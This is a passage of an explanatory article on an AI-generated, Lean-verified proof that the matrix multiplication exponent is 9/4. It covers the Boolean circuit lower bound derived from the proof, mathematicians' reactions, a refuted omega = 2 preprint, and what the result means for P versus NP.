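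Neither program can detect a misleading definition. The evidence that the definitions are not misleading is Maier's reading of the challenge file and how elementary the definitions the file needs are.

The manuscript cites two companion papers for the lower bound on networks, but the Lean proof doesn't assume any result from them. A mistake in either paper would therefore not invalidate the proof that $\omega = 9/4$. The Lean proof derives the network bound starting from Mathlib, which takes 309 of the 592 modules and nearly two thirds of the lines.

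### What mathematicians make of the proof

The argument is still hard to understand, even with a formal proof. Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University, one of the first outsiders known to have studied the paper closely, called it "poorly written, long and obfuscated", according to Faisal, who cites an article in *New Scientist*. Zamir said that researchers do not yet understand how the model arrived at the lower bound for networks. He did not suggest that the bound was wrong, and he was confident in a further result about Boolean circuits that follows from it.

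Aaronson thinks it may take years to understand this and other recent AI proofs. His working assumption is that a proof directly from OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless he learns otherwise. He has no patience for people who dismiss a result because of a minor discrepancy between the Lean proof and the written one. The missing divisions are one such discrepancy, and a page of algebra from 1973 deals with them.

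In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), written eleven days before the matrix paper appeared, the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says that he believes claims verified in Lean, but that this belief is basically an appeal to authority. He would not say that he knows OpenAI's results to be true until he has studied them and convinced himself. This is a reasonable standard for knowledge, though few mathematicians could meet it for most of the theorems they use.

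People can understand a new proof quickly when it is short, as happened with the upper bound. OpenAI's October proof took 13 pages, and Shpilka posted an exposition within the month. By then other mathematicians were finding their own proofs. The proof of the lower bound is more than eight times as long and uses an unfamiliar theory. On 5 December, Go Check Yourself still listed human peer review of the manuscript as open, and OpenAI's own record for the formalization listed its review status as "unchecked".

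OpenAI's unformalized work has been less reliable. The company withdrew the three unformalized manuscripts with the sign error less than 24 hours after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

Only three of the 722 papers were withdrawn, but those are just the ones with errors that someone found in a day. The withdrawals are a good reason to doubt Aaronson's working assumption when a manuscript has no formal proof. They give little reason to doubt $\omega = 9/4$, which has one, but the 111 pages of prose could still contain a wrong sign that misleads a reader trying to learn the method.

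### A preprint that claims ω = 2

Sun's *Tensor Degenerations for Matrix Multiplication* claims a different value, $\omega = 2$. Its main theorem is that over every field and for every $n \ge 5$, the tensor for multiplying two $2^n\times2^n$ matrices has border rank at most $2^{2n+1}$, only twice the number of entries in the product. This would give $\omega \le 2+\frac1n$ for every such $n$, and hence $\omega = 2$.

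The formal theorem rules this out, because it implies that the border rank for these matrices is at least $2^{9n/4}$. The claimed upper bound is smaller than this lower bound when $2n+1 < \frac94n$, that is, when $n>4$. So every case of Sun's main theorem is false. The table gives the four sizes for which the preprint describes separate constructions.

| Matrix size | Border rank at most, according to Sun | Border rank at least, since $\omega=9/4$ |
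|---|---|---|
| $32\times32$ | 2,048 | 2,436 |
| $64\times64$ | 8,192 | 11,586 |
| $256\times256$ | 131,072 | 262,144 |
| $1{,}024\times1{,}024$ | 2,097,152 | 5,931,642 |

The preprint's weaker construction for $32\times32$ matrices has a border rank of 2,128, which is also too low. For $16\times16$ matrices, both formulas give 512.

Sun also describes an exact algorithm for $1{,}024\times1{,}024$ matrices with 278,921,216 multiplications, slightly fewer than the 282,475,249 that Strassen's method uses. The lower bound allows this number, which is 47 times the theorem's minimum, but rules out the border-rank construction from which Sun derives the algorithm.

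The theorem doesn't show where the mistake is. Sun's preprint comes with exact computer checks, but such checks can confirm every identity they test without showing that the identities together imply the theorem. In a Lean proof, the kernel must check that implication too.

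## The Boolean circuit lower bound found inside the proof in December 2026

The first half of OpenAI's proof gives a lower bound for networks that test a list for repeats. The bound also holds for Boolean circuits, since these convert into networks of about the same size. A circuit that decides element distinctness (whether all items in a list are different) on $n$ input bits therefore needs at least on the order of $n(\log n)^\eta$ gates, for some constant $\eta > 0$. Nobody had previously proved a bound that grows faster than $n$ for general Boolean circuits computing an explicit function in P, or even in NP.

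Ryan Williams of MIT and Or Zamir noticed this when they read the paper after its release. Williams had earlier proved one of the best-known lower bounds for a restricted type of circuit. According to Faisal, *New Scientist* reported their discovery on 4 December, and OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Faisal also writes that OpenAI had not flagged the result anywhere in the paper. That may be too strong, because Go Check Yourself points out that the paper's Proposition 2.3 already contains the translation from circuits to networks, in prose. The model therefore wrote down the step that gives the circuit bound, but apparently did not mention that the bound answers a question from the 1970s. Zamir concluded that, at least for now, people still have to decide which questions and ideas matter.

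### About three gates per input

The circuits may use any of the 16 functions of two bits as gates, and a gate's result may go to any number of later gates. According to the blog post *a reason why circuit lower bounds are hard* (2019), to prove an explicit lower bound of even $\alpha n$ gates, where $\alpha$ is a constant, one must name a polynomial-time computable function for each input length $n$ and prove that no circuit with $\alpha n$ gates computes it when $n$ is large.

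The first condition makes this difficult. Claude Shannon showed that most functions of $n$ bits need about $2^n/n$ gates (Korten and Pitassi, 2024), but his counting argument doesn't identify any of them. Researchers also had large bounds for functions much harder to evaluate. *Hardness Magnification Near State-of-the-Art Lower Bounds* (2021) lists a superpolynomial one for MAEXP, a class that allows exponential time. For functions in P, the best bounds were only a constant times $n$.

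Those bounds come from gate elimination, which can be illustrated with the function that is 1 when at least two of its $n$ inputs are 1. In the smallest circuit for this function, some gate takes two inputs directly, say $x_1$ and $x_2$. If neither of them went to any other gate, the rest of the circuit would receive only one bit of information about them. But it has to distinguish whether $x_1+x_2$ is 0, 1 or 2, because for the function to be 1, the other inputs must contain at least two 1s in the first case and at least one in the second, and need not contain any in the third. So one of the two inputs, say $x_1$, goes to at least two gates.

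Now set $x_1 = 0$. Each of those gates then depends on only one other bit, so we can delete it and adjust its neighbours. The smaller circuit computes the same function of $n-1$ inputs. We can repeat this until two inputs are left, which still need one gate. The original circuit therefore had at least $2(n-2)+1 = 2n-3$ gates.

Like the substitution method for tensors, gate elimination runs out of variables after about $n$ steps. A better bound requires a function for which each step removes more gates, and the number of cases to check grows quickly. Norbert Blum reached about $3n$ in 1984. *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination* (Carmosino, Dang and Jackman, 2026) gives the record as $3.1n - o(n)$, which Jiatu Li and Tianqi Yang proved in 2021. This bound holds for affine dispersers, functions that stay non-constant even when their inputs must satisfy many linear equations. In April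 2026, the paper still listed a superlinear bound for any explicit function as an open problem.

Much larger bounds exist for formulas, which are circuits in which each gate's output goes to only one other gate. Eduard Nechiporuk's 1966 method gives one for element distinctness itself. If all but one of the words in a list of 1,024 words of 20 bits are fixed, and the fixed words are all different, the formula must decide whether the last word is among them. There are about $2^{11{,}700}$ possible sets of 1,023 different words, and each requires a different function of the last word. If the bits of that word occur $L$ times in the formula, fixing the other words can produce at most $16^L$ different functions, so $L$ is at least 2,925. The same is true of every word, so the formula contains at least about three million occurrences of input bits, or 146 for each bit of the list.

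This argument fails for circuits because a circuit can use the same gates for every word. We therefore can't add up the counts for the 1,024 words, and we get only a linear bound.

The circuit for one input length may also have nothing in common with the circuit for the next. According to *a reason why circuit lower bounds are hard*, this makes lower bounds for circuits much harder to prove than lower bounds for algorithms that have to handle every length.

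### Turning gates into vertices

A selector is a small circuit that shows every part of the translation. It outputs $b$ if $a=1$ and $c$ if $a=0$, using three gates:

$$g_1 = a \text{ AND } b,\qquad g_2 = (\text{NOT } a) \text{ AND } c,\qquad g_3 = g_1 \text{ OR } g_2 .$$

The second gate counts as one gate because it computes one of the 16 allowed functions. The input $a$ goes to two gates, but an edge in a network has only two ends, so a copying vertex turns $a$ into two edges, $a'$ and $a''$. The network has five vertices, and each entry in their tables is 0 or 1.

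| Part of the circuit | Edges at the vertex | The entry is 1 when |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ goes to two gates | $a,\ a',\ a''$ | all three bits are equal |
| first gate | $a',\ b,\ g_1$ | $g_1 = a' \text{ AND } b$ |
| second gate | $a'',\ c,\ g_2$ | $g_2 = (\text{NOT } a'') \text{ AND } c$ |
| third gate | $g_1,\ g_2,\ g_3$ | $g_3 = g_1 \text{ OR } g_2$ |
| output | $g_3$ | $g_3 = 1$ |

The value of the network is a sum over the 32 settings of the inner edges $a', a'', g_1, g_2, g_3$. For $a=1$, $b=1$, $c=0$, the copying vertex contributes 0 unless $a'=a''=1$. The gate vertices then contribute 0 unless $g_1=1$, $g_2=0$ and $g_3=1$. Only one setting gives a nonzero term, and the sum is 1. If we change $b$ to 0, the only setting consistent with all the gates has $g_3=0$, so the output vertex makes this term 0 too. There is never more than one nonzero term, so taking the sum modulo 2 doesn't change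 it.

The same construction works for any circuit with $n$ inputs and $s$ gates. If a bit has $k$ uses, a chain of $k-1$ copying vertices supplies them. The circuit has $n+s$ bits, counting inputs and gate results, and these have $2s+1$ uses in total, two for each gate and one for the output. If every bit has at least one use, the network needs

$$(2s+1)-(n+s) = s+1-n$$

copying vertices. Together with the $s$ gate vertices and the output vertex, that makes $2s+2-n$, which is 5 for the selector. Element distinctness depends on every input bit, and we can delete any gate whose result goes nowhere, so this count applies to it. The limit of $n+3s+2$ vertices that Go Check Yourself proved is more generous because it also allows for unused bits.

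### The bound and its Lean proof

For all sufficiently large $w$, a network that tests a list of $n_w = 2^w\cdot 2w$ bits has at least $n_w w^\eta$ vertices. By the count above, $2s+2-n_w \ge n_w w^\eta$, so a circuit for the same test has

$$s \;\ge\; \frac{n_w\,(w^\eta+1)}{2} - 1$$

gates. Since $w$ is close to $\log_2 n_w$, this is of order $n(\log n)^\eta$. It covers only particular input lengths, such as 20,480 bits for $w=10$ and 45,056 for $w=11$. For a length in between, we can use the longest list that fits and ignore the remaining bits, which costs a constant factor.

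Zamir had said, according to Faisal, that extending OpenAI's Lean proof to circuits would take only a small amount of additional mathematics. Go Check Yourself published such an extension on 5 December, the day after the *New Scientist* article. It defines circuits with all 16 kinds of gate and unlimited reuse, proves that they translate into networks, and applies the network bound to a single list. The result is

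$$s \;>\; \frac{n_w w^\eta - 3n_w}{4},$$

which has a smaller constant factor but grows at the same rate. The extension takes the network bound as a hypothesis, and OpenAI's own Lean proof supplies it. A computer has therefore checked the whole argument for the circuit bound.

The theorem would be trivially true if a mistake in the definitions meant that no circuit counted as deciding element distinctness, because the lower bound would then apply to nothing. *Go Check Yourself* ruled this out by constructing a circuit in Lean for every $w \ge 1$. The circuit compares all pairs of words, bit by bit, and then combines the answers. For $w=10$, there are 523,776 pairs and the circuit uses 20,951,039 gates. The Lean file proves only that the size is at most $4n_w^2$, or about 1.7 billion gates for $w=10$, but any finite size is enough to show that a circuit exists. The definition does fail at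 $w=0$, where the list has no bits and the formal model has no circuits, but this doesn't affect the bound, which concerns only large $w$.

The bound also covers circuits that take guessed bits as extra input, because networks can sum over those bits. For the bound to apply, the number of guesses that make the circuit output 1 must be odd for lists without repeats and even for all other lists.

### How weak the bound may be

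Nobody knows the value of $\eta$, and if it is small, the bound is useless for lists of any realistic size. The formula from *Go Check Yourself* gives a positive number only when $w^\eta$ is greater than 3. If $\eta$ were 0.01, $w$ would have to exceed $3^{100}$, or about $5\times10^{47}$, and the words would be twice that many bits long.

Some of this weakness comes from rounding. The exact vertex count gives a better formula, which is positive for every $w$. Any circuit that depends on all its inputs needs at least $n-1$ gates, so a positive bound alone is not very useful. The old record of 3.1 gates per input bit is a more useful comparison, although it is for a different function. The table shows how large $w$ must be for each formula to exceed that record.

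| $\eta$ | Formula in Lean is positive | Formula in Lean exceeds $3.1n$ | Exact count exceeds $3.1n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 15.4 | 5.2 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 237 | 27 |
| 0.1 | 59,049 | $7.5\times10^{11}$ | $1.4\times10^7$ |
| 0.01 | $5\times10^{47}$ | $6\times10^{118}$ | $4\times10^{71}$ |

For $w=40$, the list would fill about 11 terabytes. Even with the exact count, the bound would exceed 3.1 gates per bit at that size only if $\eta$ were at least about 0.45. It might not apply even then, because the theorem holds only for sufficiently large $w$, and nobody knows how large $w$ must be.

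Nobody can raise the bound above order $n\log n$, because circuits that sort the list are that small.

### Multiplying matrices of bits

None of this gives a better lower bound for multiplying matrices with Boolean circuits. Two $n\times n$ matrices of bits have $2n^2$ entries, and each gate has at most two inputs, so multiplying them modulo 2 takes at least $n^2$ gates. Nobody has proved a bound that grows faster than $n^2$. For an upper bound, an arithmetic circuit without divisions becomes a Boolean circuit if we replace each addition modulo 2 with exclusive-or and each multiplication with AND. The October algorithms therefore give Boolean circuits with about $n^{9/4}$ gates. The exponent for matrices of bits could be anything from 2 to 9/4.

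The second half of OpenAI's proof doesn't close this gap, because it requires a bilinear algorithm, and nobody knows how to extract an equally small one from a Boolean circuit. The new circuit bound doesn't close it either, because it applies to testing lists.

The 35 days that Gasarch gave for a proof of the $n^{9/4}$ bound for Boolean circuits would end on 3 January 2027, but the number is partly a joke. In the same post on Computational Complexity, Gasarch writes that 35 days without a better algorithm would have convinced him that 9/4 was optimal. He adds that his 98-year-old mother, who thinks that $\omega = 2$, "might still be right" for Boolean circuits.

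### P versus NP

P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Any polynomial-time algorithm yields circuits with a polynomial number of gates. As Korten and Pitassi explain, a proof that some problem in NP has no such circuits would therefore show that P and NP differ.

A proof of P ≠ NP by this route would need a lower bound that exceeds $n^2$, $n^3$ and every higher power of $n$. The new bound is far smaller. For $n=10^{12}$, $n\log_2 n$ is about $4\times10^{13}$, while $n^2$ is $10^{24}$. Further work on element distinctness cannot produce the required bound, because the problem is in P and sorting solves it with about $n\log n$ gates.

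*Hardness Magnification Near State-of-the-Art Lower Bounds* describes other problems, about the complexity of strings, for which a small improvement in the lower bound would be enough to give a superpolynomial bound. One is to determine, from the full table of a function's values, how small a circuit for the function can be. These results don't apply to element distinctness, so they can't be used with the new bound.

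On 25 November, before the news of the Boolean circuit lower bound, Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that "a proof of P ≠ NP is not far". He had just seen the lower bound for matrix multiplication and, a few days earlier, proofs from OpenAI and Anthropic of VP ≠ VNP, the counterpart of P ≠ NP for arithmetic circuits. Neither result implies P ≠ NP.

Zamir was more cautious. He told *New Scientist*, as an illustration, that a chance he had put at 1 per cent the day before might now be 5 per cent, according to Faisal. He stressed that this doesn't make a proof likely.
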